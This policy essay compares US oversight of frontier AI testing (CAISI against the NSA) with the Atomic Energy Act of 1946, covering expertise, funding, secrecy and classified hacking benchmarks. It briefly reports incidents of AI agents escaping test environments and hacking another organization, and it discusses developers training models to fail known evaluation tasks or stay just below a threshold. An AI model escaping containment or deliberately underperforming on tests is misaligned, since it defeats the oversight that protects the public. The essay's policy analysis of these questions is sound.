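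These objections mostly concern international agreements. Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) likewise discusses the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world. Even if such an agency proves impossible for AI, the United States would still have to decide who should test models domestically.

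The lack of a countable material does affect that decision, though, because it leaves more to the judgment of the official in charge, so it matters more who that official is. Horowitz and Kahn contrast nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks, with AI, whose value rises by degrees. The 1946 Act could define most of what it controlled by naming plutonium and enriched uranium, although it let the AEC add other materials. No such substance identifies a covered frontier model, so someone has to decide how much hacking ability qualifies a model as one. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides.

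### Weapons and commercial products

At the start of the 1946 Act, Congress called the military significance of the bomb "evident" but declared that nobody could yet determine how civilian uses would affect society. It wanted atomic energy to raise the standard of living and strengthen private competition, as long as the common defense came first. Congress gave the program to civilians partly in the hope that these uses would develop.

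AI is already a commercial technology. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power still supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, while AI has applications across the economy. They expect even most military uses to involve work such as decision support rather than weapons. This strengthens the argument that a defense agency shouldn't be in charge. In 1946, a general who gave civilian work a low priority would mainly have held back reactors that nobody had built yet. If an official today persuades a company to delay a general-purpose model, the delay immediately affects the company's customers, including those with no interest in hacking or weapons.

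But the same breadth makes the compromise of 1946 difficult to copy. Klyman and Piliero explain that the boundary between civilian and military uses of nuclear technology is fairly clear. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States has agreements on this basis with nearly 50 countries. An AI system can't be limited to peaceful uses in the same way. If it can help a chemist develop a drug, it may also help someone make a neurotoxin.

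The phrase "military applications" limited what the Military Liaison Committee could see, but it would be nearly useless as a boundary for cyber evaluations. The same model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair its own systems or help the NSA break into a foreign network. A military committee operating under the 1946 wording could reasonably ask to see almost every cyber test that CAISI ran, which is the breadth of access that critics objected to in 1946.

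Horowitz and Kahn conclude that AI is "not a weapon at all," but they wrote ten months before Anthropic held Mythos back from general release because of what it could do to computer systems. The Cairo Review essay treats that decision as an admission by a leading company that it could not release some capabilities like an ordinary product. Both are partly right. Most people who use AI aren't attacking anything, but a few abilities of the best models now interest armed forces much as a weapon would. If those abilities become governments' main concern, AI will look more like atomic energy in 1946, and it will be harder to keep the military out of AI oversight and more important to decide what it may do there.

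### Who had the job first

In 1946 supporters of civilian administration had to take the atomic program away from the army. Without a new law, the army would have kept running it. AI testing began in the Commerce Department, so advocates of civilian testing are trying to keep a role for an agency that already does it.

CAISI's supporters should have an easier task than McMahon did, since they don't have to move laboratories or persuade an army to give up its bombs. But because no statute protects CAISI's role, the president can move its work elsewhere by signing an order, as happened with the classified benchmark. They therefore need a statute as McMahon did, though to keep the work at CAISI rather than to take it from the army.

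A House draft bill from June 2026 would formally authorize CAISI and give it $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. That is about ten times the allocation that the Associated Press reported. Less than three months earlier, the White House had told Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI. The draft stays within that limit, at least formally, because CAISI already exists.

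Even with that money, CAISI would start much weaker than the AEC did. The commission received much of the army's expertise along with the Manhattan Project's property. Under the House draft, CAISI would get a budget and a legal mandate, but the NSA would keep its specialists and classified systems. To repeat what it did in 1946, Congress would have to transfer part of the NSA to the Commerce Department, a far larger change than either the draft or OpenAI's plan proposes.

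### The atomic scientists and the AI employees

The physicists who fought the May–Johnson bill had an unusual advantage because the public had just learned that they had built the atomic bomb. The National WWII Museum quotes a description of them as "awesome creatures indeed to have built the bomb." Members of Congress knew little about atomic energy and had few other people to ask.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." Like the atomic scientists of 1945, they had helped to build a powerful technology and were warning the public about it. But the scientists were trying to defeat a bill, and every member of Congress they met could vote on it. The employees' letter, judging by its title, was about the speed of development. Someone who wants companies to slow down could be content with testing by CAISI, the NSA or a new agency, so the letter may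 put pressure on Washington to act on AI without making civilian administration any more likely.

The two groups also had different relationships with their employers. The physicists had worked for a government program that many of them expected to leave, and they were asking for more freedom in their own profession. Employees who call for a slower pace are asking for limits on their own companies' products. This may make them more believable, since they would also be hurt to some extent by those limits, but they have more to lose by speaking out.

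AI employees do have one strong source of leverage, which is that their companies need them. The Cairo Review essay predicts that if they refused to do defense work, officials would respond with whatever tools they have, including export controls, their power as customers, and perhaps emergency production laws. A successful revolt could therefore leave the military with more power over the companies.

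The two campaigns differ most in the events behind them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that the bomb's spectacular effect and the sense of crisis led leaders between 1944 and 1951 to seriously consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The atomic scientists could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI had caused no mass deaths when Klyman and Piliero compared the two technologies in 2024. Advocates of stronger AI oversight mostly have to argue from test results, smaller incidents and forecasts, which puts them in a weaker position to ask Congress for a new law.

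### Which lessons carry over

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy and thinks many critics expect too much of the comparison. A historical case can supply useful concepts, show why a policy would fail elsewhere, or make an ambitious proposal seem respectable. Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence is an example of the last use. MeriTalk reported that the bill's penalty of up to 20 years in prison was similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

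The comparison can also mislead. The Energy Department said on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* cites an expert named Stewart, who worries that this sort of arms racing, together with a retreat from regulation, will make AI's problems worse. The wartime project is a poor guide to oversight anyway, because Congress replaced that arrangement in 1946.

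Lessons that depended on owning or guarding atomic materials do not apply to AI. A government monopoly would mean taking over an established industry, civilian custody cannot keep the military from using software that companies sell to it, and no chip quota is equivalent to an amount of plutonium too small for a bomb. The story of civilians winning control from the army doesn't fit either, because the army never ran AI testing.

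The argument about peaceful uses carries over, and it is stronger for AI than it was for atomic energy. Congress can also follow the principle behind the Military Liaison Committee, which gave the armed forces information and a right of appeal but no vote. It would need to define their access by particular tests or risks, because "military applications" would cover too much. The 1946 Act is also a good example of how to legislate when little is known about a technology. Congress wrote into the Act that it would need revision, required the Atomic Energy Commission to report when new uses became practical, and rewrote the law eight years later.

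The case for civilian oversight can be made from drug and aviation regulation, without the atomic precedent. Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear comparison, but their preferred models include the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, both civilian bodies. The atomic case is most useful against the claim that a technology has become too important to national defense for civilians to run, since Congress put the atomic bomb under civilian control a year after Hiroshima.

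## Expertise and access to secrets

The best argument for giving a defense or intelligence agency the lead is that only they can fully understand the test results. On this view, the worst dangers from AI in the next few years are cyberattacks and biological and nuclear weapons. To judge how much a model adds to these dangers, testers must know what attackers can already do, how the weapons work and where the country's defenses are weak. Much of that knowledge is classified, and the security agencies have it, along with cleared staff and secure computers, so they should run the testing.

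Most of the officials who favor giving intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models have said so only anonymously. Shortly before the June order, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) described a dispute over such a plan between Commerce Department officials and national security aides. One person called it a "knife fight". *'It feels like early COVID'* (Gold) reported the same split later in the year. Some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work.

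People who have spoken on the record tend to accept part of the argument for putting the NSA in charge without endorsing its conclusion. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, asked for access to every model but did not claim the lead. In a letter to the White House, Senator Budd's office (2026) praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" but asked that CAISI be allowed to keep working alongside it. Egan, Michaels and Withers go furthest in accepting the need for secrets. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they write that only government expertise and classified data allow a thorough assessment of weapons risks. Yet they want CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risk.

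### Which dangers require secret knowledge

The evidence that AI is dangerous is strongest for cyberattacks. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Rudd had told him that Anthropic's Mythos, when turned on the government's own networks, "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours" (Defense One, 2026). This is a senator's account of a general's remark, without details on how many systems the NSA tried or how much help the model had. But only an agency with access to those systems could have discovered this.

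Much of the rest of cyber testing does not depend on secrets. Banks and hospitals run commercial software, and a tester without a security clearance can measure how well a model finds flaws in it. Classified knowledge is important for judging whether a model threatens military networks or can do anything that foreign intelligence services can't already do.

The need for secret knowledge is clearest when testing what models know about nuclear weapons. A physicist without a clearance could judge whether a model's account of a bomb was plausible, but not whether it matched a secret design. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that hardly anyone outside government can check whether models know classified information and might leak it. Unlike the supporters of an NSA lead, he concluded that CAISI is "essential for this testing". His position is consistent as long as some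 of CAISI's testers have clearances or work with people who do.

The usual list of dangers also leaves out a model that acts against its developer's wishes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organization. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. The NSA's specialists could help trace and contain these cyberattacks, but no foreign government or criminal had ordered them. To find out why the models acted this way, investigators also need people who study how training shapes a model's behavior.

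Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), said that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Access to classified information about weapons would not fix these problems with testing.

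### Who holds the knowledge

No single security agency has expertise in all three dangers on the list. The NSA is strong in cyber operations, the Energy Department's laboratories have the nuclear specialists, and much of the government's biological expertise is in health agencies. In July 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the government was well equipped to test models for weapons risks and named the Energy Department as a place to build the tests. If the NSA led all testing, it would have to borrow biologists and nuclear scientists from other agencies, as CAISI does.

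The claim about secure computers is true but incomplete, because the agencies have somewhere to run a frontier model but still have to get one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that Mythos ran more efficiently on the newer chips intended for the spy agencies, though it could also run on the previous generation. That month the government was finalizing a classified contract to keep Anthropic's products available to the NSA. The June export controls then temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta reported.

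The security agencies' staffing is less certain than this argument requires, partly because of deep cuts at CISA. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that the NSA avoided steep cuts, but that a politically motivated purge of its leaders in 2025 could make it harder for the agency to coordinate the tests. The Brennan Center often criticizes the administration, and the NSA can lose senior leaders without losing the technical specialists below them. The NSA is probably still the government's best judge of what a model can do to a well-defended network.

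### What CAISI can do without leading an intelligence agency

CAISI said in May 2026 that it had done more than 40 evaluations. That total includes work done before and after models were released, and it doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was. Some of the results are public. In September 2025 CAISI compared leading American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found that DeepSeek's were more expensive to use, easier to attack in certain ways and more likely to repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. It published an evaluation of another DeepSeek model in May 2026.

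CAISI has also helped developers directly. Egan and colleagues cite accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic that work with CAISI and its British counterpart exposed weaknesses in the companies' defenses against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the two institutes also helped it improve its security and risk monitoring. Companies have some reason to speak well of government testers, but these were specific technical findings that they could use.

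CAISI draws on the TRAINS task force (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) for knowledge it lacks. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, set up the task force in November 2024 and became its chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Department of Defense, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024), one of the ten laboratories, described the task force's purpose as addressing critical safety and security concerns about AI.

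Members of TRAINS develop tests together, assess national security risks and conduct red-teaming exercises, in which they attack a system to find its weaknesses. Specialists from other agencies can also join CAISI's own evaluations, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. A weapons scientist with a security clearance could therefore write the sensitive questions and judge the answers, while CAISI dealt with the company and studied the model's general behavior. President Biden adopted a similar division of testing in 2024, so a civilian lead does not require CAISI to reproduce the NSA's expertise in-house.

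TRAINS is weak because it depends on cooperation, and on the White House allowing it. After CAISI announced its agreements with three developers in May 2026, the White House had it delete the announcement and, according to Gold, told it to stay out of interagency meetings. CAISI chairs the task force, which can do little if its chair cannot meet the members. The 1946 Act handled this better because it legally required both sides to share information. CAISI has no legal right to learn what the NSA knows.

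### What the security agencies lack

Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had earlier led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making models act as their developers intend. Christiano has estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for alignment and control will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Someone who takes that estimate seriously will want the lead tester to understand those methods as well as it understands hacking.

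The NSA may employ such researchers too, and outsiders would not necessarily know. The Department of Defense supports relevant work through its research agency, DARPA, which was due to join CAISI and the National Science Foundation in a program on how models work internally and how to keep them under control. CAISI may also be losing its advantage, since Gold describes Christiano as a former adviser and the Associated Press reports other departures. The case for a civilian lead based on expertise depends on a few people who could earn more elsewhere.

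AI companies' trust gives CAISI another advantage, though a limited one. Senator Budd's office calls CAISI's experts a trusted resource for leading laboratories, and much of the industry would prefer to deal with CAISI on testing. The Department of Defense labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company in such a dispute might hesitate to give the department an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

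But Anthropic kept working with the NSA during the dispute, and the contract under negotiation in May was to bar the use of its model on Americans' data. Companies will evidently work with an intelligence agency if the terms suit them. A civilian department can lose their trust too, and Commerce imposed the export controls on Anthropic. Egan and colleagues mention a developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against helping the government assess weapons risks because the results might lead to liability or regulation. That worry would exist whichever agency ran the tests.

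The choice of agency could also affect work with foreign partners. The NSA has close ties with allied intelligence services, but many of the bodies that test AI abroad are civilian. CAISI has an agreement with the British institute to share research and testing, and the two governments formally committed to advancing that partnership in September 2025. The United States also hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in 2024. Putting the NSA in charge would not end these contacts, but foreign civilian institutes might find it harder to exchange methods and staff with a spy agency.

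### Money and staff

CAISI is small, although published figures for its funding differ, mostly because only some include a $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal program that helps agencies update their computer systems. Agencies usually have to repay such awards within five years, so annual appropriations are a more reliable guide to what CAISI can spend on permanent staff, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the latest figure.

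| Source | Figure for CAISI | What it counts | Comparison with the UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedScoop | $10 million | Money appropriated for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years | None |
| Associated Press | $10 million | Annual allocation, without the loan | About one-eighth of the British budget |
| Transformer | About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the loan, spread over two years | The UK has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff |
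| Gold | Under $15 million and about 30 staff | Total annual funding, with no breakdown | The UK has three times the staff |
| Egan and colleagues | $10–20 million | Fiscal 2025; the top of the range matches the appropriation plus the whole loan | $88 million for the UK in fiscal 2026 |

Most of the difference between the comparisons comes from the British figure of $88 million. It is almost six times CAISI's funding if one counts $15 million, and almost nine times if one counts only the $10 million appropriation. The UK's initial commitment of about $134 million is a separate sum, and comparing it with one year of CAISI's budget would exaggerate the gap. Even $10 million may be too high for some years. Egan and colleagues think the amount committed in fiscal 2024 may have been closer to $6 million.

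By November 2025 NIST had received almost 60 percent of the loan and had repaid 20 percent. It was unclear which account the repayments came from. If they came from CAISI's appropriation, the loan gave the center more money in one year at the expense of another.

A staff of 30 cannot test every important model in depth. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold that CAISI lacked the companies' technical staff and computing power, though its agreements with them might help. Egan and colleagues propose $59.2 million a year, enough for 100 employees, including ten cyber experts and ten biology experts. Of that, $5 million would go to computing. Congress has considered larger sums, but money alone won't solve the problem. Kratsios told a House committee that people with these skills can easily earn more in the private sector, so the NSA must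 also find them hard to recruit.

The NSA's budget is secret, so no similar table can show how much it spends on testing AI. The agency is surely far larger than CAISI, but its size is weak evidence of how many of its staff can evaluate a frontier model, and so a weak reason to give it the job. Congress could also pay for the civilian staff that Egan and colleagues propose with a very small part of the federal budget.

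### The British test case

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is a better-funded civilian tester. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no direct power to regulate companies. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency and closest equivalent to the NSA. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

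The arrangement even gives the intelligence services access to models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the institute, the civilian body that had the relationship with the developer. Britain, whose intelligence services are the closest to America's, is thus a counterexample for American officials who fear that a civilian lead would shut out the NSA.

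The British institute also seems to produce useful results. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited it with several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is a rough measure, since companies choose what to include and CAISI may have unpublished findings. The gap could also come from differences in funding and staff rather than from the institute's links with GCHQ.

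Britain's example shows that a tester can use an intelligence agency's knowledge without belonging to the agency. But the example has limits for the United States. Most frontier developers are American, and the two governments work differently. Britain has not tried putting GCHQ in charge, so the institute's success does not prove that GCHQ would have done worse. An interim director from GCHQ also brings an intelligence background into a civilian agency, which some opponents of the NSA's role might dislike.

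### Participation or leadership

The need for secret knowledge justifies guaranteeing the NSA and the Energy Department a part in testing, letting the NSA run tests on classified networks, and letting nuclear weapons scientists judge AI models' answers about nuclear weapons. It does not justify giving either agency the lead on everything else, because specialists with security clearances can work with a civilian tester, and much of the work depends on understanding the models rather than on knowing secrets.

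The guarantee would mean nothing unless the security agencies had early access to the models and could take serious disagreements to senior officials. They would also have to give CAISI enough information to understand their findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes another way to combine the two kinds of expertise. The Department of Defense would choose federally funded research centers to check the standards for evaluating models. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for the trusted partners that receive models early. The proposal would bring in outside specialists who could catch mistakes in a classified process.

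The argument for putting a security agency in charge becomes much stronger if CAISI stays at about 30 people. If CAISI had to rely on the NSA for staff, computers and judgment, as the Atomic Energy Commission relied on soldiers to run its storage sites, it could be formally in charge while the NSA interpreted the test results.

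## Secrecy and public accountability

Civilian agencies tend to publish what they learn and security agencies tend to classify it, as supporters of civilian oversight often expect. NIST produces measurements and standards for anyone to use, while most of the NSA's work is secret. But civilian control does not guarantee openness. The Atomic Energy Commission, the usual model of a civilian overseer, ran one of the strictest secrecy regimes in American law, and civilians in the White House told CAISI to stop its public reports in 2026.

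### Restricted data

The 1946 Act created a legal category called "restricted data," which covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Data in this category stayed secret unless the commission decided that publishing it would not harm the common defense and security.

Restricted data was classified automatically, whereas most government information becomes classified when an official decides that it should be. The government later used this rule against *The Progressive*. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of government secrecy rules, calls such data "born classified" and explains that the only decision left to officials was whether to release it. The reasoning was that a new discovery might matter so much to national security that it needed protection before any official had heard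 of it. If a physicist using her own money had worked out a better way to enrich uranium, her discovery would have been classified before she told anyone. Quist writes that Congress has never imposed such far-reaching controls on any other subject. The category still exists, and the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it in almost the same terms.

The maximum penalty for disclosing restricted data was death if the person intended to injure the United States, and the penalties applied whether or not the person had obtained the data lawfully. Congress also made it a crime to acquire restricted data, or to remove or destroy records of it, with intent to harm the country or help a foreign one. No prosecution could begin without the attorney general's express direction. The FBI had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of everyone the commission hired, except in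 emergencies, and of anyone a contractor or licensee wanted to give access to restricted data. Veterans of the Manhattan Project could keep working while the FBI completed their investigations.

McMahon's first bill favored open research. Congress retreated from this partly because of the spy case and partly because nobody could clearly separate "basic scientific information" from "related technical information". The section's title changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an online history of the law. The final text still directed the commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms", but only as far as security allowed.

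The rules applied to allies too. British and Canadian scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but the Act barred exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The penalties for passing on restricted data to help "any foreign nation" made no exception for allies. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, says that the restrictions caused a rift with both countries and led Britain to develop its own nuclear weapons. Congress did not loosen the restrictions for weapons partners until 1958.

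Some of the secrecy habits that the commission inherited from the army had civilian origins. Many scientists resented General Groves's rule that people should receive only the secrets they needed for their own tasks. Quist traces the rule to the National Defense Research Committee, the civilian body that Vannevar Bush chaired from 1940. Its leaders adopted the rule before the army took over atomic research, to convince the armed forces that professors could keep secrets. The civilian commission was in a similar position after 1946, since its critics would have treated any leak as proof that the army should have kept control of the bomb.

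### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI had never published most of its evaluations. After its joint reports with its British counterpart in 2024, the reports it published on individual models were mostly about Chinese models, which it compared with American ones. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and reported that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models. The following May it published a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it judged to be about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, as NIST notes.

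Cairncross and other officials gave the instruction to stop about a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The halt was to last while the administration put the executive order into effect, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that the entire administration was working closely together, but her quoted comments gave no reason for the halt.

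CAISI still published some of its work over the summer. On July 17 it released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it had finished nine days earlier (CAISI, 2026). It found the model as capable at hacking as an American model released in February. On July 23 CAISI and the British institute published a joint report on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which they updated in August. The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which seems to describe the autumn better than the summer. In late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest news on CAISI's page at NIST.

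Members of both parties objected. On June 30 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible." He argued in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He evidently saw no conflict between publishing and the NSA's role.

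Members of Congress asked sharper questions in August. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026), dated August 3, five Democrats asked six senior officials for the public standards by which the government decides that a model is too dangerous to release or export. They also asked which agencies make that judgment, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can challenge a decision. Ten days later, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to ask for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports (Khanna, 2026). He also raised press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The Action Plan had specifically called for research on both, though it called for publishing the results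 "as appropriate."

The White House withheld both CAISI's results and the framework that sets the terms for companies that volunteer. The June order classified the process for measuring models but not the framework. In August MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that the administration had not said what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

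### What a classified benchmark hides, and from whom

A hacking benchmark consists of tasks, a way to score them and, in this case, a threshold for designating models. Classifying the process can hide all three, along with each model's score and the reasons for any designation.

Developers will probably learn how their own models scored. But Hickok points out that employees without security clearances may not, and those employees may include the engineers who would have to fix whatever the testers found. Many of the people who defend banks, power companies and other critical infrastructure will not learn the scores either, although the order is largely meant for their benefit.

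Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings but cannot repeat in public what they hear. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also worked in secret, but it had a legal right to be informed. The order gives no committee a comparable right to information about the AI benchmark.

Independent researchers cannot check whether the tasks measure what the NSA thinks they measure, or whether it applies the threshold consistently across companies. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process knows enough to catch a mistake. The public may not learn which models the government has designated, so a hospital could buy a covered frontier model without knowing it.

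The order is still far narrower than the Act of 1946. It classifies the government's own benchmark, whereas the Act's restricted-data rule applied to anyone who discovered something about atomic energy. A university can still write a public hacking test and publish the scores, but it usually can't get an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, so the government's results are hard to replace.

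### Why the government might keep results secret

Physicists provided one of the best examples of useful secrecy before the government took any interest. In 1940, scientists in the United States chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks publishing the American results might have changed the German program significantly. Leo Szilard was one of the first to withhold papers, and five years later he led the campaign against the War Department's secrecy rules.

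The closest equivalent in AI is a test built on real attacks. If the tasks include unfixed software flaws, publishing them would give criminals a list of targets. A foreign intelligence service could learn even from a description of the tasks which kinds of attack the government can detect and which it has overlooked. Hickok, who opposes much of the order, accepts that classification is meant to prevent such disclosures. Results are also sensitive when the target is a government network, because a high score reveals that the network is weak. Attackers can also learn from a published report which model to use.

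Secrecy also protects the test. If a company trained its model on published tasks, the score would show little about how the model handled unfamiliar ones. This can happen by accident, since developers collect training data from much of the internet. The usual concern is inflated scores, but a developer might prefer a low one here, because a high score brings government attention and perhaps a delay. It could train its model to fail tasks it knew about while preserving most of the model's ability to hack, or stop just short of the threshold if it knew exactly where that was.

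Finally, companies may cooperate more if their results stay private. Testing is voluntary, so a company that expected an embarrassing report could decline. This constrains CAISI as well as the NSA, though it is a reason to keep companies' results confidential rather than to classify them.

### Why it might publish them

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. According to Quist, the Manhattan Project's rule that people should know only what their own jobs required delayed the work significantly at least once, and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge. An AI hacking benchmark is less dangerous to handle than enriched uranium, but it is easier to get wrong and outside critics would improve it, because there is no agreed way to judge how dangerous a model is from its success on a set of tasks.

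Defenders also need the results. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model had attacked a simulated company network from start to finish in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of software flaws. Attackers could learn something from this, but they would soon be able to test the model themselves, since its developer was about to let anyone download it. Security staff at small companies, who have less time to experiment, probably gained more. The balance would be different for an unreleased model, because a report might be an attacker's only source of information about it.

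The senators argued that customers may choose a Chinese model if they cannot predict when the government will restrict an American one. In June, Anthropic had to disable two models for all users within hours of a government directive that cited an undisclosed security concern. According to the U.S. Senate letter, a Chinese AI laboratory's stock price roughly doubled after the suspension. A stock price can rise for many reasons, and the suspension rested on export controls rather than the benchmark. But the senators' argument also applies to a secret threshold, because a company cannot plan to meet a standard it does not know.

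There is also a democratic argument for disclosure, which does not depend on any practical benefit. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that decisions with large public consequences "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye." The Associated Press compares AI testing with crash tests, whose results the government publishes for every car buyer. The comparison works for the principle of disclosure but less well for the method. Carmakers can know the crash test in advance because designing a car to pass it usually makes the car safer, whereas a model that has memorized a hacking test, or learned to fail it, is no safer.

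### Partial disclosure

The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure mostly concern different information. Attackers could use the test tasks, and companies could game them. Congress and the public mainly need to know who decides, by what standard and with what result. Overseers could therefore publish a good deal without revealing the tasks.

| Information | Main risk of publishing it | A possible compromise |
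|---|---|---|
| Who decides, deadlines and appeals | Very little | Publish in full |
| Names of designated models | Directs attackers to the most useful models; may hurt sales | Publish when the model is released |
| Scores | Show which models are best at which attacks | Publish broad comparisons |
| Threshold | Developers can stop just short of it | Describe the abilities that count, but withhold the exact cutoff |
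| Test tasks | Teach attackers and spoil the test | Publish old tasks after replacing them |
| Flaws that nobody has fixed | Give direct help to attackers | Tell whoever can fix them, and publish later if at all |

An unclassified summary with a classified annex is the simplest of these arrangements, and the senators wanted their own answer in this form. The Kimi K3 report shows that a useful summary is possible even for hacking. UK AISI and CAISI used both public and private tests. Without printing a working attack, they reported that the most capable models could run code of their choice on the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 never did. However, the agency chooses what to put in a summary. If CAISI did drop its findings on censorship, as Khanna's letter suggests, readers of the later reports could not have known what it had found. A rule listing the required contents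 would reduce this problem.

Testers can also keep the tasks secret without classifying them. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that in August 2026 NIST started a program that tests models on data their developers have never seen. The program begins with image analysis, where a leak would do little harm, so it is not yet a template for hacking tests. But it does separate two aims that classification combines: keeping dangerous knowledge from enemies and keeping a test fair, which only requires storing the test data securely.

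Where the tasks really are dangerous, outsiders with clearances could review them. The research centers that the Federation of American Scientists has in mind, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. They could tell the NSA if its benchmark was wrong. They would be less convincing as a check on the Department of Defense, because the department would choose them and funds much of their work. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office would be more independent but would probably need technical help. Neither group could tell the public much, so their reviews would improve the test more than public accountability.

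Delayed release is especially suited to software flaws. A flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people have installed the patch, so a dangerous report may become harmless within months. Knowledge of how to build a weapon stays dangerous for longer, and some results on biological or nuclear dangers may have to stay secret indefinitely. The delay also needs a fixed limit. Officials told CAISI to stop publishing while they carried out the June order, which sounded temporary. The administration finished its framework in August, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November.

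### Habits and rules

Secrecy depends more on the rules than on which agency leads. The Atomic Energy Commission kept secrets because Congress made secrecy the default and backed it with prison terms. CAISI published reports on Chinese models when the White House wanted them, and largely stopped publishing when it wanted silence. An agency can also publish despite close ties to an intelligence service. In July 2026, UK AISI, which works with part of GCHQ, released its own results on the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models. Civilian-led testing can still be secret, since CAISI's agreements with developers provide for classified tests.

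The choice of agency still matters where the rules leave officials discretion. An NSA employee normally has to get a finding declassified before publishing it, while CAISI's staff can start from an unclassified report. Over many small decisions, that difference would probably make CAISI more open, if the White House did not interfere. But the public would learn more from a law requiring the NSA to publish a summary of every designation within a fixed time than from moving the benchmark to CAISI with no duty to publish.

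## Overseers that use or promote what they oversee

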